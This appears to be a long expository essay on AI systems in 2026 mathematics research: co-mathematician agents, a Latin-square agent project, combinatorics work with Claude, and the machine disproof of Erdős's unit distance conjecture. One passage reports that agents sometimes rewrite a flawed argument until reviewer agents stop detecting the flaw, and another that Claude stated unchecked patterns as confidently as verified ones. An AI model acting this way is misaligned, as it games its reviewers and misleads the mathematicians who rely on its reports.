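Lackenby used Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a team of agents that runs on the company's Gemini models. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) explain that the user talks to a coordinator, which sets up parallel workstreams. Each workstream writes a report and can finish only when all its AI reviewers approve. For Lackenby's problem, the coordinator set up one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it.

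The strategy that worked apparently came out of the attempt to disprove the statement. According to Zheng and colleagues, the workstream began by searching for presentations that are not "just finite". It found two, and then a general method for producing more. This didn't settle the question, because a group has many presentations, and finding one that is not just finite doesn't rule out another that is. The workstream was about to stop with a sharper conjecture when a reviewer agent found a way to prove the original statement, and the workstream switched to writing up that proof.

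The proof uses a lemma that B. H. Neumann published in 1954. If two elements satisfy *u*⁻¹*vu* = *v*² and *v*⁻¹*uv* = *u*², then both equal 1. To see why, we can simplify *u*⁻¹*v*⁻¹*uv* in two ways. The second equation turns it into *u*⁻¹*u*² = *u*, and the first turns it into *v*⁻²*v* = *v*⁻¹. So *u* = *v*⁻¹, which means that *u* and *v* commute. The first equation then becomes *v* = *v*², so *v* = 1 and therefore *u* = 1.

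Any relation can take the form *r* = 1, where *r* is a product of generators and their inverses. The construction adds a new generator *b* for each relation and replaces *r* = 1 with the pair

*r*⁻¹*br* = *b*² and *b*⁻¹*rb* = *r*².

Together these force *r* and *b* to equal 1, so the group stays the same. If we drop the first equation of a pair, the second still allows *r* = 1 with no restriction on *b*. The powers of *b* can then all be different, and the group is infinite.

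Dropping the second equation is harder to analyse, because *r* = 1 would still force *b* = 1. The proof therefore starts from a presentation with no redundant relations, so deleting *r* = 1 from the original list gives a group *H* in which *r* is not 1. The new group consists of *H* and a second group, generated by *r* and *b*, glued together along the powers of *r*. Such a combination is infinite if both groups contain elements outside the shared part. The second group always does, and so does *H* unless it consists entirely of powers of *r*. The agents had no argument for that case. A reviewer agent rejected the proof, and Lackenby received it with a warning that it was incorrect.

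He read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". The reviewer's objection also made him realise he knew how to fill the gap. If *H* consists of powers of *r*, then *H* is cyclic (generated by one element), and so is the original group. Lackenby treats cyclic groups separately, presenting the one with *n* elements by the relations *x*ⁿ⁺³ = *y*³ and *x*ⁿ⁺⁴ = *y*⁴. Together these imply that *x* = *y* and *x*ⁿ = 1, while either one alone gives an infinite group.

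The gap was real but very small. Adding the relation *r* = 1 to a group that consists of powers of *r* leaves only the identity, so the problem arises only for the trivial group. The relations *x*² = 1 and *x*³ = 1, for example, define the trivial group. The construction turns them into four relations, and dropping one of the four leaves a group with just six elements. Someone who knows group theory can see that such an exception does not threaten the strategy, but the agents could not get past it.

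The system confirmed Lackenby's fix and wrote up the proof. Lackenby then generalised the theorem to groups with Property (FA), which means that whenever the group acts on a tree, it fixes some point of the tree. A final AI review found two minor mistakes. The paper's referee noticed that a similar argument works for groups that contain no non-abelian free subgroup, a class that includes all solvable groups. The final proof does not assume either property. It shows that every finitely presented group has a finite presentation in which dropping any relation leaves a group that lacks Property (FA) and contains a non-abelian free subgroup.

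However, the construction adds more generators and relations than necessary. For the symmetries of the square, it turns two generators and three relations into five generators and six relations, although changing σ³ to σ⁻¹ would have been enough. Lackenby asks whether every finite non-cyclic group has a just finite presentation with the smallest possible number of generators.

### Who gets good results from the co-mathematician?

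Lackenby concluded that "the system works best when the user is familiar with the area". He didn't consider this a drawback, since he saw no point in having it solve a problem he knew nothing about.

His own case fits this view, but it is a success the developers chose to present, and he had advised them on the system's design. The developers report that some other users found the system less effective. The reviewer agents also cause problems. When an agent cannot repair a flawed argument, it occasionally rewrites the argument until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. In other cases the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision, which users call a "death spiral". Lackenby was lucky that the reviewer's objection stayed visible, because he knew from it exactly where to look.

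Mathematicians who used Co-Scientist, another Google system, had a similar experience. For *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues*, Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) began with two broad questions about sets of group elements. These questions produced some useful ideas, but the strongest answers came after a mathematician had broken the problem into precise intermediate questions. Rezchikov, another early user of the co-mathematician, valued it partly for its failures, which quickly showed him that one approach would not work. He says he could easily have spent a week on that approach.

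### The imbalance of a Latin square

In a project on Latin squares, a researcher directed an AI agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could write and run programs. The researcher's decisive contribution was to change the question. Xia, Gomes and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the work in *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* from the logs of about 15 sessions over five days.

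The project concerned distances between the rows of a Latin square. The distance between two rows is the sum of the number of columns each symbol moves from one row to the other. In the 4 × 4 square with rows 0123, 1230, 2301 and 3012, the 0 moves three columns between the first two rows and the other symbols move one each, so the distance is 6. Between the first and third rows, every symbol moves two columns, so the distance is 8. Four of the six pairs of rows have distance 6 and two have distance 8, so the average is 20/3.

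The imbalance is the sum of the differences from this average, ignoring signs. Here it is 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 4/3, or 16/3. For an *n* × *n* Latin square, the average distance is always *n*(*n* + 1)/3. An imbalance of zero means all pairs of rows are equally far apart, as in the 3 × 3 square with rows 012, 120 and 201. Balanced squares are useful in farm trials, where a treatment's position in the field can affect the result.

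If *n* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, the average is not a whole number, so the imbalance cannot be zero. Nobody knew how small it could be. Xia and colleagues prove that in this case it is at least 4*n*(*n* − 1)/9. For *n* = 4 this bound is 16/3, so no 4 × 4 square is better balanced than the one above.

### A dead end and a new question

The researchers were originally looking for an algebraic rule for perfect permutations, which are orderings of the numbers 0 to *n* − 1 that can serve as the first row of a balanced square. Each further row comes from adding 1 to every entry in the row above, with *n* − 1 wrapping around to 0. A fast solver listed all 672 perfect permutations for *n* = 12, and the agent studied their structure with algebra software. For sizes from 3 to 17, the agent found an algebraic construction only for 3 and 5. At *n* = 18, the solver ran for an hour without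 finding any perfect permutation.

The human researcher then dropped the search for balanced squares and asked how small the imbalance can be when zero is impossible, a question the agent had not suggested. The agent had a file of failed approaches, some marked "do not retry", which kept it from going back to them.

For *n* = 13, the agent first calculated a simple lower bound. The average distance is 60⅔, so each of the 78 distances is at least 1/3 away from it, and the imbalance is at least 26. But the best square that simulated annealing found had an imbalance of 69.3. The agent looked for a reason and noticed that all the distances in this square were even. In further tests, the distances in other squares were also even.

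The proof is short. The difference between two whole numbers is even exactly when their sum is even. The distance between two rows is a sum of differences between column numbers, so it is even exactly when the sum of all those numbers is even. Each of the two rows contributes every column number once, so this sum is twice the total of the column numbers, which makes the distance even.

This more than doubles the lower bound. For *n* = 13, the even numbers closest to 60⅔ are 60 and 62. The distances must average 60⅔, so the deviation is smallest when two thirds of them are 60 and one third are 62. The average deviation is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 8/9, so the total is at least 78 × 8/9 = 69⅓. Simulated annealing had already found an optimal square. The same calculation gives the general formula.

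Getting from the new question to the proof took about an hour. The agent also compared the bound with the best of all 576 Latin squares of size 4. There is a formal proof in about 340 lines of Lean.

Xia and colleagues think a person would probably have missed the even distances unless they were looking for them. This may be too generous to the agent, because statisticians use the same distance, called Spearman's footrule, to compare rankings and know that it is always even. But nobody on the project seems to have made the connection, and the agent found the pattern by investigating a number that looked too high.

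Simulated annealing then found squares that reach the bound for every eligible *n* up to 52. Earlier computer searches had not found an optimal square even for *n* = 10. The lower bound holds for all eligible sizes, but the researchers have no rule that produces an optimal square for each of them.

### Four reviewers and one good objection

The agent claimed that its first proof covered all Latin squares, but the proof relied on a property of circulant squares, in which every row is a shifted version of the first in the sense above. The researchers sent the proof to four leading LLMs for criticism, and one of them spotted the error. The repaired proof uses only the parity of the distances and their fixed average. Work on the formal proof showed that the agent had also confused a permutation with its inverse.

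The same round of reviews also produced a confident suggestion to build good squares from the inverses of numbers modulo a prime, which would supposedly give an imbalance that grew no faster than *n*^2.5. In experiments, the imbalance grew at about *n*^3.6, far above the optimum, which grows like *n*². Xia and colleagues saw this pattern throughout the project and conclude that the reviews were reliable for criticism but not for constructive claims.

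"Reliable" is a strong word for a panel in which three of the four models missed the main error, and the study does not count how often reviews of either kind were right. Still, the difference makes sense, because one correct objection is enough to expose a bad proof, and people can check the objection by looking at a particular step. A proposed construction has to work for infinitely many sizes, and the models' confidence or agreement does not show that it does.

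### Five problems and one calculus course

One project seems to contradict Lackenby's view that users should know the area. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) reports that his mathematical background was one university course in multivariable calculus. Between June and August 2026, he worked with Claude on problems that Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators had posed. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code, while Padhi chose the problems, ran the programs, insisted on checks and decided when to give up.

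One of the five problems they solved concerns Chomp, a game played on a rectangular bar of chocolate. Players take turns to choose a square and remove it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. The first player can always win on a bar with more than one square, but the classical proof doesn't identify a winning move. Most of the bars analysed so far have one winning first move, and a few have two. Zeilberger's challenge was to find a bar with at least three.

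Claude's program worked through about 29 billion positions in less than half an hour and found a bar with 10 rows and 42 columns that has three winning moves: row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. The column numbers decrease as the row numbers increase, and Padhi proves that this happens on every bar. A winning move leaves a position in which the next player loses. If one winning move were in a lower row than another but not further left, the opponent could answer it by choosing the upper square, which would leave the same position as playing the upper move alone. That reply would win for the opponent, so the lower move could not have been a winning one.

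Another false rule concerned positions with three full rows of *b* squares and a tail of *q* single squares below them. For every *b* from 2 to 6, the player to move loses exactly when *q* = 2*b* − 3. For *b* = 7 the formula gives 11, but the correct value is 12. A similar rule for four full rows also held for five values and failed at the sixth. Padhi concluded that "five confirmations are not a pattern". Claude had reported such patterns as confidently as identities it had verified symbolically.

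Padhi also published a catalogue of errors. Rounding in one program made a problem appear to have no solution of any size. A wrong sign spoiled two days of output, and he traced it only because the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term. Comparison with a known value exposed every error in the catalogue, none of which was caught by reading the output. He therefore tested each new method on a solved problem first. Before calculating one five-dimensional quantity, a number with 8,367 digits, he ran the method on the four-dimensional case. The method reproduced the published answer in under three minutes, whereas the original calculation had taken almost 36 hours.

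Claude also tended to propose approaches as new when they were old ones in different notation. Padhi found that he could stop this by asking it what result would show that a proposed approach was wrong. If Claude could not answer, the approach was almost always a repeat.

These methods allowed someone with little training to contribute a great deal, but they work best when the results can be compared with a known number. Lackenby had no such number, so he had to read an argument and judge that its one flaw was harmless. Padhi believes that Claude working unsupervised would have produced a confidently worded document with substantial errors.

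### Understanding as a limit on speed

Najib Idrissi, an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, uses LLMs for most parts of his research, including finding references, writing code, looking for counterexamples and proving theorems. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes a routine much like the one in the Latin square project. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

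He worries most about a single error in the middle of sound mathematics, such as an extra hypothesis that slips in or a theorem that does not apply. The agent made this kind of error when it confused circulant squares with all Latin squares. He also finds the models' writing poor, because they write several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the main point only in passing.

Idrissi thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even without an illuminating proof. But if an AI system answered a question that had bothered him for years and he still could not see why the answer was true, he would not consider the work "done".

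In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI raises overall productivity by only around 50%, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours. Doing mathematics also involves thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the results until they are clear, and AI is still bad at some of this.

For dynomight, doing mathematics has to include understanding it, and that requirement limits the pace however good AI becomes. But dynomight thinks people are still far from that limit, partly because they have automated parts of their old routine and haven't yet found a new one.

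## The unit distance problem: a machine's proof and its human readers

Lackenby and Padhi took part while their AI systems were still running, whereas with the unit distance problem, most of the human work began after a machine had produced a proof. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

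Lijie Chen ran the model, which produced the proof in a single attempt. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had found old solutions to several Erdős problems the previous autumn, checked it. Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI then studied the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version, followed by a reflection from each of the nine.

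### Erdős's grid

A row of *n* points spaced 1 apart has *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid of *n* points with the same spacing has nearly 2*n*. Erdős found more pairs in the grid by using a longer distance. Two grid points are √5 apart if they differ by 1 in one coordinate and by 2 in the other, so a point well inside the grid has eight other points at that distance. At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and at distance √1105 it has 32. Shrinking the grid by the right factor makes the chosen distance 1.

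The number 65 is 5 × 13, and 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17. Each extra prime doubles the number of partners, and we can see why using Gaussian integers. A Gaussian integer is a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1, and it marks the grid point (*a*, *b*). Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 splits into two Gaussian integers that are mirror images, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). To find a point at distance √65 from 0, we choose one factor of 5 and one factor of 13 and multiply them. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Another prime adds another choice between two factors, which doubles the number of points.

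But longer distances need larger grids. The next usable prime is 29, so going from 32 partners to 64 takes a grid with about 29 times as many points. Each further doubling uses a larger prime, so the grid has to grow by a larger factor each time. Erdős's construction has about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. That is eventually more than any fixed multiple of *n*, but less than *n*^1.001 or any other power with a fixed exponent above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement reaches such a power.

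He also proved an upper bound of order *n*^(3/2). Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two of the *n* points have at most two partners (points at distance 1) in common. If every point has *d* partners, there are about *nd*²/2 ways to pick a point and two of its partners. There are only about *n*²/2 pairs of points, and each pair has at most two common partners, so *d* is at most about √(2*n*). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent from 3/2 to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since.

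Terence Tao gives a reason for this in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). If we count pairs of points whose difference lies on the parabola *y* = *x*² instead of the unit circle, a grid *n*^(1/3) wide and *n*^(2/3) high does have about *n*^(4/3) pairs. Any improvement for the circle must therefore use a property that the parabola lacks.

Most experts believed the conjecture. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, which poses the disproof as a formalisation task in Lean, Morrison mentions a 2025 theorem that seemed to support it: for typical ways of measuring distance in the plane, *n* points have at most about *n* log₂ *n* pairs at distance 1. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. On 16 April 2026, Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, put the question on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to show that they are not all easy. He did not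 expect the solution that came a month later.

### A sequence of larger number systems

The Gaussian integers are the simplest of many similar number systems. Adding √3 gives numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3. Each takes four ordinary numbers to describe, so this system has degree 4, while the Gaussian integers have degree 2. Primes can split further in the larger system. The prime 13 equals both (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*) and (4 + √3)(4 − √3). With both *i* and √3, it splits into four factors. These form two mirror pairs, so 13 alone now gives two choices between two factors.

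In a system of degree *D*, a suitable prime splits into *D* factors, which form *D*/2 mirror pairs. Tao roughly estimates what this could achieve. If we multiply *t* primes, all of size about *T*, we can choose one factor from each of *tD*/2 pairs, which gives each point about 2^(*tD*/2) partners. The set needs about *T*^(*tD*/2) points for this, so each point in a set of *n* points has about *n*^(log 2/log *T*) partners.

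In Erdős's grid, *D* is always 2, so *n* can grow only if we use more primes. The primes then get larger, and the exponent log 2/log *T* falls towards 0. The OpenAI model kept the set of primes fixed and let *D* grow. *T* then stays the same as *n* grows, and so does the exponent in this calculation.

Numbers of higher degree are still ordinary complex numbers, so each marks a point in the plane. But these points are so dense that even a small disc contains infinitely many. To select finitely many, the proof uses every version of a number. In the system with √3, replacing √3 by −√3 gives a second version. A number can be tiny in one version only if it is large in another. For example, 7 − 4√3 is about 0.07, but 7 + 4√3 is about 13.9. If we keep only the numbers whose versions are all below some limit in absolute value, finitely many remain. They form part of a regular lattice in *D* dimensions,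 and projecting that part onto the plane gives the point set.

### Two lemmas

The proof of Alon and colleagues rests on two lemmas, one about geometry and one about arithmetic.

For the geometric lemma, suppose a system contains a set *U* of numbers whose versions all have absolute value 1. We take the window of all numbers in the system whose versions all have absolute value at most *R*, and a smaller window with limit *R* − 1. If *x* is in the smaller window and *u* is in *U*, then *x* + *u* is in the larger window and, in the plane, exactly 1 away from *x*. Each point of the smaller window is therefore at distance 1 from at least as many points of the larger window as *U* has members.

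The smaller window contains fewer points, by at most a constant factor per dimension. The lemma requires *U* to have at least *u*^*f* members, where *f* is half the degree and *u* is a constant above a threshold that depends on how thinly the numbers of the system are spread. If the threshold stays fixed and the members of *U* have a common denominator that doesn't grow with *f*, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount as *f* goes to infinity.

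In some number systems, one version of a number can have absolute value 1 while another version does not. The proof avoids this by starting with systems in which every version of every number is real, and then adding *i*. In the resulting systems, if one version of a number has absolute value 1, all its versions do.

The arithmetic lemma supplies the set *U*. A number divided by its mirror image has absolute value 1. For example, (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5, which is at distance 1 from 0 because 3² + 4² = 5². We would like to choose a factor from every mirror pair, multiply the chosen factors, and divide the product by its mirror image. In most large systems, though, the factors of a prime are ideals rather than numbers. An ideal is a set of numbers that behaves like a factor even when no single number does.

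Ideals fall into finitely many classes, and the quotient of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. If there are more products than classes, some class contains more than one product. We fix one product in the class with the most products and divide the others in that class by it. Dividing each resulting number by its mirror image gives a member of *U*. The lemma implies that *U* has at least as many members as the number of products divided by the number of classes.

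Both the number of classes and the thinness of the lattice depend on a quantity called the discriminant, which usually grows too fast as the degree rises. In the 1960s, E. S. Golod and I. R. Shafarevich constructed infinite towers of number systems, each containing the one before, in which the discriminant grows more slowly and is at most a constant to the power of the degree. All the losses then have the form of a constant to the power *f*. The number of products has the same form, and its constant can be made larger than theirs.

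### What the nine mathematicians changed

Alon and colleagues call their version "digested", and Tao uses the same word for his own account. A digested proof is a machine's proof that people have understood, shortened and explained. The original proof was already correct, and people had edited its exposition once using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bloom thinks the people at OpenAI and the nine outside mathematicians still improved it significantly.

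The main simplification came from Sawin, who read the proof and saw that a single prime is enough. The model had used many primes and taken one factor from each mirror pair, so every pair gave two options. This required enough primes for the options to outnumber the losses, and all of those primes had to split completely throughout the tower. If we instead take *k* factors from each pair, with repetition, and choose how many come from each side, every pair gives *k* + 1 options. Increasing *k* then adds options without adding primes. Alon and colleagues give an example in which the prime is 101.

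They also worked out an explicit exponent, 1 + 6.24 × 10^(−38). The excess over 1 is so small partly because they chose the smallest *k* that works, about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, so the gains barely exceed the losses. Doubling *k* in their formula would give about 1 + 2.5 × 10^(−20). They wanted a short proof and did not try to get a good exponent.

Third, they traced where the ideas came from. Jordan Ellenberg, later a member of the FunSearch team, and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument with ideal classes to study number systems, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof needs. Coding theorists had used such towers to construct codes and dense sphere packings, problems that are already high-dimensional, whereas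 the model used them for a problem in the plane.

The digested proof takes only a few pages for a reader with a first graduate course in algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, one of the nine, says this made checking fairly smooth and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

### From 1.014 to 1.036

At the same time, Sawin looked for a better exponent. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) proves that the number of pairs can exceed *n*^1.014. The paper is about as long as OpenAI's original, although Sawin sharpened every step.

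Both OpenAI's proof and the digested version need primes that split completely in every system of the tower. Such primes tend to be large, and larger primes increase the number of points the construction needs. Sawin made a large difference by allowing primes that split only partly, which lets him use small primes such as 2, 3 and 5. He uses 22 primes between 2 and 179, with at most 50 factors from each pair, instead of one prime with 7.6 × 10¹⁷ factors.

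He also found that, without improvements to its basic lemmas, the method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, which is below the upper bound of 4/3.

Others immediately began to tune his construction. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page in the collection of constants that Tao helps maintain, a forum user called mlewko reached 1.0318 on 21 May by using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find better parameters, with 1,082 primes instead of 22. Within days Naslund, also working with ChatGPT, improved several of the estimates in the proof and reached 1.03583, which was still the record in July. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates*, developed open-source software to check such parameter choices and tested it first on Sawin's.

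### A second machine and Tao's digestion

Like OpenAI's model, Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found a disproof. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a test at Anthropic in which several isolated copies of Mythos worked on the problem. One copy then summarised their ideas and passed them to a new group. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model.

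The known results from Mythos are weaker. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper hosted by Anthropic, improves on Erdős's grid by enough to refute the precise form of his conjecture, but the exponent in its bound still tends to 1. Tao discusses another construction that people found with the help of Mythos. It uses number systems that contain *i* and the square roots of several primes, and it doesn't need Golod–Shafarevich towers. It gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*) unit-distance pairs, which is more than Erdős's grid gives but fewer than *n*^(1 + ε) for any fixed ε > 0 once *n* is large.

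Tao wrote his post as an exercise in understanding the constructions with as little algebraic number theory as possible. In his comparison, Erdős's construction keeps the degree fixed and increases the number of primes, OpenAI's keeps the primes fixed and increases the degree, and the simpler Mythos construction increases both. The comparison makes the OpenAI construction look much less isolated. Tao can easily imagine somebody first finding the Mythos construction as a natural modification of Erdős's and then improving it with Golod–Shafarevich towers. It would have been hard to guess such a gradual route from the OpenAI proof alone.

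### Sums and products

The best evidence that people had understood the construction is that some of them soon used its main idea on another famous problem. Erdős conjectured that every set of *n* numbers, if *n* is large, has close to *n*² different sums of two members or close to *n*² different products. For example, the numbers from 1 to *n* have only 2*n* − 1 sums but many products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture for the real numbers before the end of May, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*.

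In the blog post *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) explains what the two disproofs have in common, writing for readers who know as little algebraic number theory as he did a month earlier. He starts with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, which has 26 sums and 25 differences. If we form all lists of *d* members of the set and add or subtract them entry by entry, we get 26^*d* sums and 25^*d* differences. However large *d* is, the number of sums is about the 1.012th power of the number of differences. Both disproofs likewise start from a gain of a constant factor and raise it to the power of the dimension. The difficulty is to keep the resulting set on a line or in a plane, and number systems of high degree make that possible.

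The starting point for sums and products was a known construction that nearly works. It multiplies each member of a set *P* of consecutive whole numbers by each member of a set *G* of powers of 2. The resulting set has somewhat fewer than the maximum number of both sums and products. The reduction is small because powers of 2 are so sparse, with only 20 of them up to a million.

Bloom and colleagues replace *G* with units, which are numbers whose reciprocals also belong to the number system. In a system where each number has *d* real versions, they take the units whose versions all lie between *e*^(−*Y*) and *e*^*Y* in absolute value. There are at least (*cY*)^(*d* − 1) of these for some constant *c*, and multiplying by one of them stretches each version by at most *e*^*Y*. For fixed *Y*, the number of these units and the total stretching both grow exponentially with *d*, so the units are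 no longer sparse and the saving becomes a fixed power of the size of the set.

They also had to show that different choices from *G* and *P* give different products. If two products were equal, some unit other than 1 would have all its versions very close to 1. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a short argument that rules this out. If *u* is such a unit, every version of *u*² + 1/*u*² − 2 is at least 0 and less than 1. The product of all the versions is a whole number, so it must be 0. Then *u*² = 1, and since *u* is close to 1, *u* = 1.

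Apart from this suggestion, Bloom and colleagues describe the final proof as almost entirely human, though they credit OpenAI's counterexample with inspiring them to try large degrees. Their proof needs far less number theory than the unit distance construction. The larger of the two counts is at most about *n*^(2 − 0.00000087), which is a very small saving.

The conjecture is still open for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest. Lemley and Chew (2026) prove in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that sets built this way cannot be counterexamples within any one fixed number system. Counterexamples of this type need number systems of growing degree.

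### Why had people missed it?

Bloom thinks that to find the unit distance construction, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number systems, and know enough class field theory to recognise that suitable towers exist. Each of these conditions is fairly unlikely, and few people would meet all four.

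Jacob Tsimerman came close to finding the counterexample. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he had briefly looked for one that used varying number systems of bounded degree. He also thought of increasing the degree but considered it "a very scary dynamic". One has to choose the size of the primes and the window, the number of factors, and how much splitting to require, and it is hard to keep one's intuition while all of these change together. His experience suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the third of Bloom's conditions, since somebody could look in the right general area and still give up.

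In the companion paper, Sawin explains why giving up seemed reasonable. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger number system and take ever larger windows. The result then depends on how many primes of each size split in the system. By a version of the prime number theorem, that number is essentially the same for every system, so the calculation reproduces Erdős's bound whatever the degree. Someone who tried a few systems would see no sign that a larger degree helps. The advantage appears only if the primes stay fixed while the degree grows.

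Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. The record of the model's reasoning gives this some support. Arul Shankar reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. At one point the model considers whether the enormous degree of some constructions is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The public can read only OpenAI's summary of this reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, so it is hard to tell how many dead ends the model pursued.

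Melanie Matchett Wood believes that people with the same expertise as the nine could have found a counterexample a month earlier if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as the nine later spent on the AI's proof. She adds that without the AI's proof, nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group.

The sum-product result makes Wood's claim more plausible, because four people quickly found a second counterexample, though they already knew that large degrees could work. A group assembled to find a counterexample would also have had an important hint from being asked to look for one, since most people who worked on the problem had been trying to prove the conjecture. We can't now test whether such a group would have thought of fixing the primes and increasing the degree. Wood's more useful point may be that the relevant knowledge existed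 but belonged to people who did not work on the problem. Daniel Litt draws a similar conclusion and worries that specialisation has made mathematicians miss some good results.

### Gowers's hints

Timothy Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening considering whether AI might soon end mathematics as a human activity. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea, while he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky.

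To examine this reaction, he proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by roughly the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He adjusts this measure to something like 2^*k* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time needed to find the proof with them, because an expert can always replace a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2^*k* possibilities. Surprising hints should also count for more than their length suggests.

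For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This hint is only one bit of information, but it is valuable because Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never considered that the conjecture might be false. He thinks that after a second, very general hint, an expert would naturally move from the Gaussian integers to other number systems. Sawin supplied a third hint, which is to try number systems of increasing degree but use primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full series of hints is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances would need a much longer one.

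Gowers admits that he is "speculating wildly", and Tsimerman's attempt shows one problem. Tsimerman had the equivalent of the first two hints and had thought of half of the third, but made no progress. For him, most of the difficulty was in the time *t*, which Gowers leaves for others to estimate. A short hint is also easier to write after seeing the solution, and Tsimerman warns against calling a proof obvious once it is complete.

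Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had written it, and he does not use the measure to play the result down. He also expects that AI will soon solve many problems that people will struggle to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### What the counterexample taught

Bloom asks whether each AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. Here his answer is a moderate yes, because the construction shows that number theory is far more useful in discrete geometry than people suspected. But it doesn't introduce a new geometric tool or reveal a hidden structure, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

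Later work fits both halves of his answer. The method contributed to both the disproof of the sum-product conjecture and Pohoata's near-optimal constructions of points with lines that avoid all the other points. The exponent in the upper bound is still 4/3. Senger (2026) released an unfinished attempt to improve it, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, a week after the announcement because so many people had suddenly become interested in the question.

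Sawin also found that the method probably cannot go much further in two related problems. One is to find how few different distances *n* points can have. Small primes help by excluding some of the possible distances, but a prime factor of size *N* reduces their number only by a factor of about 1 + 1/*N*, whereas every mirror pair in the unit distance problem at least doubles the number of products. The losses from the discriminant are about equally large in both problems, so the smaller gains from excluding distances cannot make up for them. The unit distance problem in three dimensions has a similar obstacle. The digested proof made these limits much easier to see.

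### Who deserves credit?

Wood points out that OpenAI's paper doesn't cite several closely related earlier ideas. If a person had written it, readers would assume that the author didn't know the earlier work and had come up with the ideas independently. That assumption makes little sense for a model that is in some sense familiar with the whole literature. She wants mathematicians to agree on how to cite sources when an idea comes from AI, since many people will soon write papers containing such ideas. She also warns that one published success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong, and that they may often find it easier to persuade people than to be right.

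Crediting the AI itself is simpler, at least when the user keeps track of what it did. Pohoata writes that the decisive new idea in his July paper, to use numbers whose versions add up to zero, was "entirely due to GPT-5.6 Pro". Bloom and colleagues name the one lemma that GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. Readers cannot tell from such statements whose work the model drew on.

Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, when they wrote their papers on towers, had any idea that an AI might one day use them to produce a headline result, possibly making money for the company that owns the AI. Based on the model's reasoning, he thinks it probably did use their work. He also asks whether mathematicians who make their papers freely available to everyone mean to include AI.

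## The dispute over results that people have not yet understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers at once, on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. The nine mathematicians who worked through its earlier disproof of the unit distance conjecture had only one proof to read. Many mathematicians were already objecting to how AI companies announced such results, and the release turned a general disagreement about the value of unexplained proofs into a practical problem.

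### 722 papers and ten summaries

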